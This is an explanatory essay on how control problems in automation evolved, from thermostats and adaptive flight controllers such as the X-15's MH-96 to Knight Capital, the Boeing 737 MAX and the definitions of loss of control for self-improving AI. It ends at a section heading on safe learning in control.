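# What distinguishes self-improving learning systems from earlier automation in control concerns

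## What is meant by control, automation and self-improvement?

Automation is the use of machines to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. For most of its history, it meant machines that followed fixed rules written by their builders. From the 1950s, engineers also built controllers that adjusted their own settings and programs that got better at games with practice. Some AI systems of 2025 and 2026 rewrite parts of themselves, and others help build their successors.

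People have long disagreed about whether learning machines are harder to control than earlier ones. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines may develop strategies nobody foresaw, and faster than their programmers can follow. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was an early example of machine learning, disagreed. Such arguments are hard to judge partly because several of the words in them, especially "control", have more than one meaning.

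In engineering, a controller is a device that keeps a quantity, such as temperature or speed, close to a desired value. People who fear losing control of a machine use "control" to mean people's ability to foresee what the machine will do, set its purpose, and notice and correct its errors in time. A thermostat whose dial has snapped off can still control the temperature of a room, even though the people in the house have no control over the thermostat.

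Writers on AI define the human sense of control more or less strictly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), developers lose control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's much stricter definition, under which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A company with an unpredictable system, which it can switch off at little cost, has lost control under the first definition but not the second. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues start from the people rather than the machine, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They complain that much of the literature never explains what people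 would lose. They also treat control as a matter of degree, which seems right and lets us ask the same questions about a furnace and a large AI model.

### Feedback and the thermostat

Feedback means measuring the result of an action and using the measurement to choose the next action. The opening chapter of an engineering textbook, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, explains it with a household furnace. Someone picks a temperature, the "setpoint", and a sensor in the thermostat measures the air in the room. When the reading falls a little below the setpoint, the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace lights. When the reading rises a little above it, the valve closes and the house cools until the cycle starts again. The thermostat doesn't need to detect an open window or a stronger wind, because any extra heat loss lowers the reading. Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, his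 1948 book on control and communication, gave the thermostat as an example of feedback "in which no human element intervenes".

The textbook chapter has a cruise control that puts numbers on the benefit. Let r be the speed the driver wants, y the actual speed, u the throttle angle in degrees and w the slope of the road in percent, and suppose that for this car y = 10u − 5w. A controller without feedback simply sets u = r/10. At 65 mph on a level road it is exactly right, and on a 1% slope the car drops to 60. A controller with feedback sets the throttle from the gap between wanted and measured speed, u = 10(r − y), and solving the two equations gives y = (100r − 5w)/101. Now the same slope costs about 0.05 mph. (The price is a small permanent error: the car settles at about 64.4 mph even on the flat.)

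Stronger feedback shrinks the error further up to a point, beyond which the corrections overshoot and reinforce one another. This is why a public-address system squeals when someone turns the amplifier up too far. Wiener noted that a badly designed thermostat can likewise send a house into violent swings of temperature. Even when it misbehaves like this, the thermostat cannot change its rule, however long it runs.

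### Four degrees of self-change

The thermostat belongs to the first degree, fixed automation, in which people write rules that do not change while the machine runs. It responds to temperature, but the same reading with the furnace in the same state always produces the same response.

The second degree is the adaptive controller, which adjusts its own numerical settings while running, by a rule its engineers wrote. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011), a standard textbook, describes it as two loops. The lower loop is ordinary feedback. The upper loop measures how well the lower one is performing, for instance how quickly its oscillations die away, compares that with a target, and changes the settings to close the gap. A thermostat that measured how far the room overshot each evening and shifted its switch-off point to compensate would be a simple adaptive controller. The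 design assumes that, for every condition the machine will meet, a controller of the given form would work with suitable settings, so the upper loop only has to search for those settings. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (Leite, Škrjanc and Gomide, 2025) identifies the same limit, that the settings change but the controller's structure stays as the engineers fixed it.

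In a learning system, the third degree, people write the training method, but the behaviour itself comes from training on data or experience. Wiener distinguished feedback from learning in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. If a machine uses its past results only as numbers for correcting itself, that is the engineer's simple feedback; if the results can change "the general method and pattern of performance", he was willing to call it learning. His example was an anti-aircraft gun. The guns of his day aimed with fixed tables of how aircraft tend to fly, and the gunner could switch between a few of them. A learning gun would gather statistics on its target's movements and work out new aiming rules from them. As far as he knew, nobody had built one.

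Experience changed how early learning programs performed, but their learning algorithms stayed fixed. For this reason, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes Samuel's checkers program and the perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, as learning systems.

Adaptive controllers and learning systems overlap. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), a survey of seven decades of the field, describes adaptive control itself as working "through adaptation and learning", and training a neural network is also, formally, the adjustment of numbers by a fixed rule. In practice, the two differ in the numbers being adjusted. An adaptive controller has a limited set of them, in a structure that engineers chose from a model of the machine they were controlling. A large neural network has billions of "weights", the numbers that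 determine its output, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. Leite and colleagues favour one kind of hybrid, a controller that adds and revises whole rules as data arrive, but they warn that letting such a controller build itself from nothing is risky where safety is at stake.

The fourth degree covers systems that change their own workings and systems that build their successors. A self-modifying system changes its own code, memory, weights or learning procedure and keeps the changes for later runs. Ren and colleagues describe a present-day AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, as a large trained model plus a "scaffold" of written instructions, stored memory, software tools and control logic. In their sense, an agent improves itself when its own activity produces a lasting change in either part. Writing and saving a tool for itself would therefore count,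 but a conversation that is not kept after the task ends would not.

In recursive self-improvement, the most extreme form of the same fourth degree, AI systems design and build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes this from "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed test that it cannot alter. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the test or the machinery that does the improving. Nearly all the surveyed papers concern the bounded kind.

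The four degrees rank machines by how much they can change themselves or their successors, starting with machines that cannot change either. They are a poor guide to how much harm a machine can do, since a fixed controller in a chemical plant is far more dangerous than a checkers program that rewrites its own code.

### How systems learn, and what "unsupervised" means

In supervised learning, the training examples come with answers. For example, someone labels ten thousand emails as spam or not spam, and the training method adjusts the system until its output matches the labels, in the hope that it will also classify new emails correctly.

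Unsupervised learning looks for regularities in data without labelled answers, for example by grouping customers who buy similar things. Language models get much of their ability from a closely related method, in which the system learns to predict the next word of a text and the text itself supplies the answer.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without being told which moves were good. Training then makes the moves that led to wins more likely.

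Self-play is training in which a system generates its own practice by playing or competing against itself. Reinforcement learning often uses games generated this way, but the practice need not be a game. Chen and colleagues also include systems that set themselves problems and then try to solve them.

In machine learning, "unsupervised" means that the training data has no labelled answers. Public debate often confuses this with the everyday meaning, that no human is watching. A bank could train a fraud detector on labelled cases overnight in an empty building, while its analysts could inspect every group produced by a program that has no labels. Specialists also write ambiguously about supervision. When Ren and colleagues credit self-play with growth in capability "without human supervision", they mean in context that the agents generated their own lessons, which leaves open how closely the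 engineers were following the experiment.

Chen and colleagues have a more useful scale for the everyday meaning. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change a system makes to itself. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review.

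After training, developers commonly freeze a model's weights before anyone uses it, but some systems keep learning in use. Even an agent with frozen weights may still add to its memory or edit its own instructions. Chen and colleagues sort such changes by how long they last: a revised answer lasts only for the task, an update to the weights during use may last for a session, and changes to the scaffold can accumulate indefinitely.

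### Four control questions

Control, in the human sense, breaks down into four questions that make sense for any machine:

- Can people say beforehand what it will do?
- Is its purpose the one intended?
- Is what runs the same as what was tested?
- Can people notice and correct errors in time?

Foresight is the easiest form of control, because people who know what a machine will do can refuse to install it, or put a fence round it, before it does any damage. A thermostat is easy to predict. It has one setting and a two-part rule, so anyone can work out what it will do when the room is at 60°F. The temperature swings it produces are less obvious, since they depend on the house as well as the device, but engineers can predict those too, using the mathematics of feedback.

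A machine can do exactly what people foresaw and still not do what they wanted, so its purpose has to be considered separately. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* describes a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while someone in the study shivers. The householder chose the setting and wants a warm house, but the thermostat regulates only the air around its sensor. This gap between the written goal and the wanted one is called a misspecified objective. It can also arise when a person follows instructions. In the same chapter, a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory is told to keep a reading below 300 degrees and does so by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

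Test results apply only to the machine as it was when tested. If it changes afterwards, they become out of date, possibly without anyone noticing. This is a minor concern for an ordinary thermostat, whose sensors drift and contacts wear, because a cheap thermometer will reveal the error. But some newer models learn their setpoints from a motion detector and the habits of the household. By March, such a thermostat follows a schedule that did not exist when the installer checked it in October, and the householder has not chosen every number in it. Even in a machine that nobody would call dangerous, a little learning complicates questions about testing and purpose.

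To correct a machine in time, people need a sign that something is wrong, a way to intervene, and enough time to do so. Chin and colleagues describe control as a repeating loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail when, among other things, indicators lag behind events or actions come at the wrong moment. The usual cause is the machine's speed. Wiener worried in 1960 that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", because people can take much longer to understand what a machine did than the machine took to do it. This time-scale gap, the difference between how fast a machine acts or changes and how fast people can understand and respond, favours the householder in the case of a thermostat. A well-insulated house cools slowly, people feel the cold, and the dial and the power switch are within reach. But if the furnace fails in an empty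 house in January, the pipes can burst before anyone comes home.

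## What control problems did automation have before machines learned?

A cooling house gives its owner hours to react, but people in charge of industrial plants, trading systems and aircraft may have only minutes or seconds. They had trouble keeping up with automatic machines long before any of those machines learned from data, and by the early 1980s researchers had explained much of why. Their explanations are relevant to two later disasters, one at a trading firm and one involving a new airliner, which official investigators reconstructed almost step by step. Learning cannot account for either disaster, because neither the trading system nor the airliner learned from data.

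### The work that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to design them out of the system. These designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. In the process industries she discussed, such as nuclear power, that usually meant monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

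Taking over from automatic equipment is hard partly because manual skills fade. An experienced manual operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. An operator who has spent years monitoring automatic equipment may have become a novice again, and has to take over when the process is already misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

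Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

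It is also hard to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and people who review code written by AI now face a version of it.

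She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, since feedback can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. She thought only automatic protection could handle failures that take seconds, and that nobody should build a process if engineers could not make its protection reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, which gives up some of the speed the company bought it for.

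Automation does not always make the human job worse. Bainbridge cited a pair of experiments in which people controlled a single quantity better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument is strongest for rare emergencies in systems that normally run well. She concluded that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training people.

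### Normal accidents

Operators may also face several faults at once, as they did in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory that came out of the accident, four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct yet misleading. Following their training, the operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, which made matters worse. More than half the core melted, and the whole core might have melted if a newcomer had not understood the problem about two hours into the accident.

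The sociologist Charles Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of the whole system. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. If a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, for example, a fault in one stage can cause trouble in the other. The second is tight coupling, in which steps follow a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Some systems have only one of these properties. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but has enough slack to find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents in such technologies are inevitable, and in that sense "normal", however rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

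A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely through training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high reliability theory inadequate. But Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. According to the encyclopedia article, the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. It is also difficult to test whether such rare accidents are inevitable. Still, the theory's more modest claim, that people can understand every part of a machine and fail to foresee what the parts will do together, is hard to dispute.

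### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, the program that sent orders to the exchanges, led to losses of more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the fault back nine years. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router had a feature called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until they added up to the customer's order. A counter kept the running total so that Power Peg would stop at the right amount. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program. They didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer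 detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

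From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent order after order with no working count. The router turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second.

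Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen gave no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians hunted for the fault while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. By the time they stopped it, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. Wiener imagined a similar failure in 1960, in which the owner of a bottle factory finds out too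 late that he should have stopped production.

Although Knight's failure was fast and involved a string of small faults, it was probably not a system accident by Perrow's standard, because the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the copying could have prevented it. Knight settled with the SEC (2013) for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the model before it, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in some steep manoeuvres, they made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allowed. Boeing dealt with this by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, rose too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer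 on the tail to push the nose down.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong. A pilot could raise the nose again with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. After enough of these commands, the pilots could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

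On 28 October 2018 this happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, just after a mechanic fitted a miscalibrated replacement sensor. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised the trouble and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention the cutout switches. The next day a new crew flew the aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began to give false readings after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died.

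The Lion Air pilots could not have read about MCAS in Boeing's manual. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS on 30 March 2016. The redesign let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 in the original design. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign.

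Boeing's chief executive later said that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without burdening them with system details. The committee's staff found another motive in the notes of a 2013 meeting, where employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and had called it new. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA sent out a revised emergency procedure that did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later, before the Ethiopian crash.

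The Lion Air accident had causes besides the software. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). They also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when MCAS malfunctioned (Euronews, 2019).

### The four questions, without any learning

Because both machines followed fixed rules, anyone with the code and enough time could have worked out beforehand what they would do, but only by thinking to check the right combination of events. Someone at Boeing came close in June 2016. After a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague doubted it, but added that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is what happened on both flights. At Knight, nobody had much reason to study a feature that had been out of use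 for nine years.

In both cases the machine's written instructions did not match what its owners wanted. MCAS was meant to respond to a high angle of attack, but its rule responded to the reading of one sensor, whether or not that reading was accurate. Automation did not require this design. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for a US Air Force tanker that used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. Knight's router was executing an instruction that the company had abandoned.

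The software in use did not quite match what people had tested. Knight had altered Power Peg's counter in 2005 without testing the result. Boeing had not updated some of the certification documents to describe the stronger MCAS, according to an international panel of aviation authorities, although FAA staff did observe it during flight tests. So a machine that cannot change itself can still stop matching its test results, because people change it. However, they made these changes one at a time and left records, so investigators could later date them.

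The clearest failure was that people could not correct automated systems in time. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA, which then certified a design that relied on pilots to react quickly. Knight's staff could not find the fault in 45 minutes. The crew who saved the first Lion Air flight had someone beside them who was not busy flying, rather like the newcomer at Three Mile Island.

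### A rule that people could read

After both disasters, investigators could still examine the written rule, find the exact fault and say what to change. The SEC identified the moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server. The FAA identified three faults in MCAS itself, and Boeing rewrote the software to remove each of them:

| Fault in the original rule | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | The software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
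| MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
| Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, wherever it already was | MCAS stops at a limit that leaves pilots enough control through the column |

Engineers could also reproduce the failure. In tests, they gave the revised system false sensor readings and checked that the aircraft remained controllable. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on its review. It held that safe flight should not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, which is close to what Bainbridge had recommended for very fast failures. Once the regulator had approved the new rule, every 737 MAX could have the same repair. Boeing promised that the changes would prevent the flight conditions behind the Lion Air crash "from ever happening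 again". Such a strong promise is believable only because the rule is written down and stays the same in use.

Although the rules in these cases were readable, people examined them carefully only after the losses. Fixing one rule also does not change how a company writes and checks its others. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after the market had opened. When the router failed ten months later, Knight had corrected that system but, according to the SEC, had not considered more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

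## How did engineers control machines that adjusted themselves?

Boeing's promise about MCAS depended on a rule that stays the same in use, but an adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs. Of all earlier automation, adaptive controllers are the closest to a system that changes its own behaviour, and one contributed to a fatal accident in 1967. Their history is unusually instructive because engineers could write equations describing how the machine would change itself.

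### Why aircraft needed adaptation

Every feedback controller has a gain, a number that sets how strongly it reacts to a given error. In the textbook's cruise control, the gain was 10 degrees of throttle for each mph below the set speed. No single gain works well for a fast, high-flying aircraft. Its tail surfaces have much less effect in thin air than in dense air, so a gain that suits one altitude is too weak or too strong at another.

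The rocket-powered X-15, which the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, met nearly the whole range of flight conditions in a flight of about 12 minutes. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the pressure of the oncoming air varied from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A table of gains for different speeds and altitudes would have required good air measurements throughout the flight and accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics beforehand. A "self-adaptive" controller would instead work out the gain from the aircraft's response.

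One method is model-reference adaptation. Engineers write a small mathematical model of how the aircraft should respond to the stick. The controller sends each command to both the model and the aircraft, subtracts one response from the other, and adjusts its settings to shrink the difference. An early version, which Whitaker and colleagues at MIT published in 1958, became known as the MIT rule: dθ/dt = −c·e·(∂e/∂θ). Here θ is an adjustable setting, e is the difference between the two responses, and c is a positive number. The rule moves θ in the direction that reduces the squared difference.

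A self-tuning regulator, a design that grew out of work by Karl Åström and Björn Wittenmark in 1973, fits a model of the machine under control (the "plant") to recent measurements. It then computes the controller that would be best if that model were right, and repeats both steps as new measurements arrive.

A self-adjusting controller can learn only from the effects of its own actions. If it holds an aircraft perfectly steady, it gathers very little information about how the aircraft responds. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Feldbaum called for "dual control", which would probe the controlled system enough to learn about it while being cautious enough to keep it stable. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* identifies this with what machine learning researchers call exploration and exploitation, and describes the right mix of the two as the grand goal of adaptive control.

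### A rule with a proof

The MIT rule could make an aircraft unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. During the 1960s engineers began working back from a mathematical proof of stability to a rule that would satisfy it.

A minimal example has a single number x that should be zero, such as the angle by which an aircraft's nose has strayed. It changes according to dx/dt = a·x + u, where u is the control and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, any error grows by itself. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error, u = −k·x, so dx/dt = (a − k)·x, and the error dies away only if the gain k is larger than a. Since a is unknown, the controller raises k for as long as there is an error, at the rate dk/dt = γ·x², where the positive constant γ sets the speed of adaptation.

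To show that this works, engineers use a method due to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a quantity, rather like energy, that the system can only lose. Here it is

V = x²/2 + (k − k\*)²/(2γ),

where k\* is any number larger than a, say a + 1. Differentiating V and substituting the two equations gives

dV/dt = (a − k)·x² + (k − k\*)·x² = (a − k\*)·x² = −x².

Therefore V never rises, so neither x nor k can grow without bound. V also falls whenever x is not zero. Since V starts at a finite value and cannot become negative, x must eventually go to zero. The number k\* appears only in the proof, so engineers can build the controller without knowing it.

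With a = 1 and γ = 1, starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the equations have an exact solution with x² + (k − 1)² always equal to 2. The error x first grows because the gain k is too small, and it peaks at √2, about 1.41, as k passes 1. Then the error shrinks, and k settles at 1 + √2, about 2.41.

| Time | x with no control | x with the adaptive controller | Gain k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
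| 1 | 2.7 | 1.23 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.40 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.10 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 0.02 | 2.41 |

Without knowing a, engineers can predict that the error will vanish from any starting point. They can't predict where k will settle, because that depends on the system's history. If x starts at 3 instead of 1, k settles at about 4.16. Neither final value of k equals a, so the controller eliminates the error without identifying a.

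### How the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that nothing else pushes on the aircraft. Suppose a steady wind adds a constant 0.5 to dx/dt. The error then settles near 0.5/(k − 1) instead of zero, and because x² never reaches zero, k never stops rising. If time is in seconds, k reaches about 10 after 1,000 seconds and about 92 after a million seconds (eleven and a half days). The error keeps shrinking as k rises, so anyone monitoring only x would see steady improvement.

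The proof also assumes that the control acts at once. If it acts a tenth of a second late, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds about 15.1, and k drifts to that value in about an hour. After that, x swings more and more widely, which raises k faster, and the rule cannot lower k. A half-hour test would have shown excellent and improving performance.

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at MIT showed that the published adaptive controllers had this kind of weakness. In their best-known example, the designer modeled the plant as dy/dt = −y + 2u, which is stable under any amount of corrective feedback. The actual plant also had a fast response that died out in a fraction of a second, a detail engineers routinely leave out. This response made the loop unstable at any feedback gain above about 17. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of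 Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that a command oscillating at the wrong frequency, or a small persistent disturbance in the measurements, could drive the gain up until it set off the neglected response. The related thesis, *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, covered self-tuning as well as model-reference designs.

The result caused years of argument. When a leading control journal published the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, it added a note about the discussion the paper had provoked and a commentary by Åström. Nobody had found a mistake in the stability proofs, but they assumed a plant slightly simpler than any real one, and adaptation could move the controller to the settings where that difference mattered.

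### The loss of an X-15

Some fifteen years earlier, an adaptive controller had gone unstable in flight. The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, flew on one of the three X-15s. It compared the aircraft's response with a model, as in model-reference adaptation, but set its gain more crudely. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then held the oscillation below a preset size. This kept the gain about as high as conditions allowed.

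In the 65 flights covered by NASA's 1971 report, the MH-96 made the X-15 respond to the pilot in nearly the same way in almost all flight conditions. Designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data, and the controller coped when engineers thickened one tail surface with an experimental coating. During reentry, it performed better than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s. But it compensated so well that pilots generally didn't notice when electronic parts failed, the hazard that Bainbridge later described in industrial plants. Pilots also disliked losing familiar signs, such as the nose dropping as the aircraft slowed, although NASA attributed that loss to a feature of the controller unrelated to adaptation.

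The weakness was in the signal that set the gain. Large, slow commands could overload the electronics and mask the small oscillation that made the controller lower the gain. The gain then rose too high and the loop became unstable. This happened on two flights. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and because the pitch axis was using all their movement, the pilots briefly could not control the aircraft in roll.

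On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this X-15 for the last time. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the timeline. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a scientific experiment in the wing-tip pod began to arc, and for nearly three minutes it sent electrical noise through the aircraft. The off-the-shelf motor had caused no trouble at lower altitudes, according to NASA (2015). Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control kept telling him that he looked good. The aircraft was slowly drifting off its heading, and Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a special mode that pilots seldom used. When he took over manually, he seems to have read it as though it were in the normal mode.

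At 10:34:01 Adams radioed that he was in a spin. Two seconds later ground control told him to retract the experiment and turn on the camera. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, killing Adams.

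Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They list two contributing factors: the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and a design that let a controller fault interfere with the pilot's control. The oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. However, the main causes they give are that management did not require environmental testing of experiments, and that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted the pilot. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared. The original accident board had also suspected vertigo and recommended screening future pilots for it, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The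 later analysis found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern controller that had a stability proof, but this is too strong. They simulated both the MH-96 and a modern replacement, and the replacement recovered from the simulated failure. However, they had no flight recordings, so they represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. Their simulated MH-96 aircraft also never came out of the spin, whereas the real one did. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, used reconstructed flight data and found that electrical and instrument failures substantially affected the pilot's decisions, as well as the aircraft's motion.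 A better control law can't correct a misread instrument, though it might well have prevented the final oscillation. Whether Adams could then have pulled out of the dive is uncertain.

### Bounds, dead zones and slow adaptation

Theorists responded to Rohrs by restricting the adaptation. Each standard remedy can be tried on the drifting example, in which a wind of 0.5 pushes k towards the limit of 15.1.

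The simplest safeguard is a bound on the adjustable setting, k. If the controller may never raise k above 10, k stops drifting well below the dangerous level and the error stays at about 0.06. Engineers can choose such a bound only if they know roughly the largest possible value of a and the length of the delay. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, makes this idea rigorous for a class of plants with unmodelled dynamics. Its method, projection, keeps the setting inside a boundary and requires sensors that measure the plant's whole state.

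A dead zone switches off adaptation while the error is small. If the controller ignores errors below 0.1, k stops at 6, because at that value the wind produces an error of 0.1. The controller does not remove this remaining error. If the wind turns out to be 2 instead of 0.5, k rises toward 21 and the loop becomes unstable before k gets there.

Engineers can slow adaptation by making γ small. The settings then change much more slowly than the aircraft moves, so engineers can analyse the loop as though k were fixed. With γ = 0.01, the drift takes about four days to reach the limit instead of an hour, so there is more time to notice it. But at that rate, a controller that starts with k = 0 lets x grow to about 10 before the gain is large enough to stop it. Slow adaptation is therefore safe only if the starting controller works.

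NASA drew the same lesson for its Space Launch System rocket. The design keeps a conventional fixed-gain controller and adds a simple adaptive element. This element makes the controller respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its course and less strongly when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA chose a design that engineers could relate to classical stability margins. In 2013, it flew the design on an F/A-18 aircraft through more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. However, according to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems remained an open problem long after the early 1980s.

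### Safe learning in control

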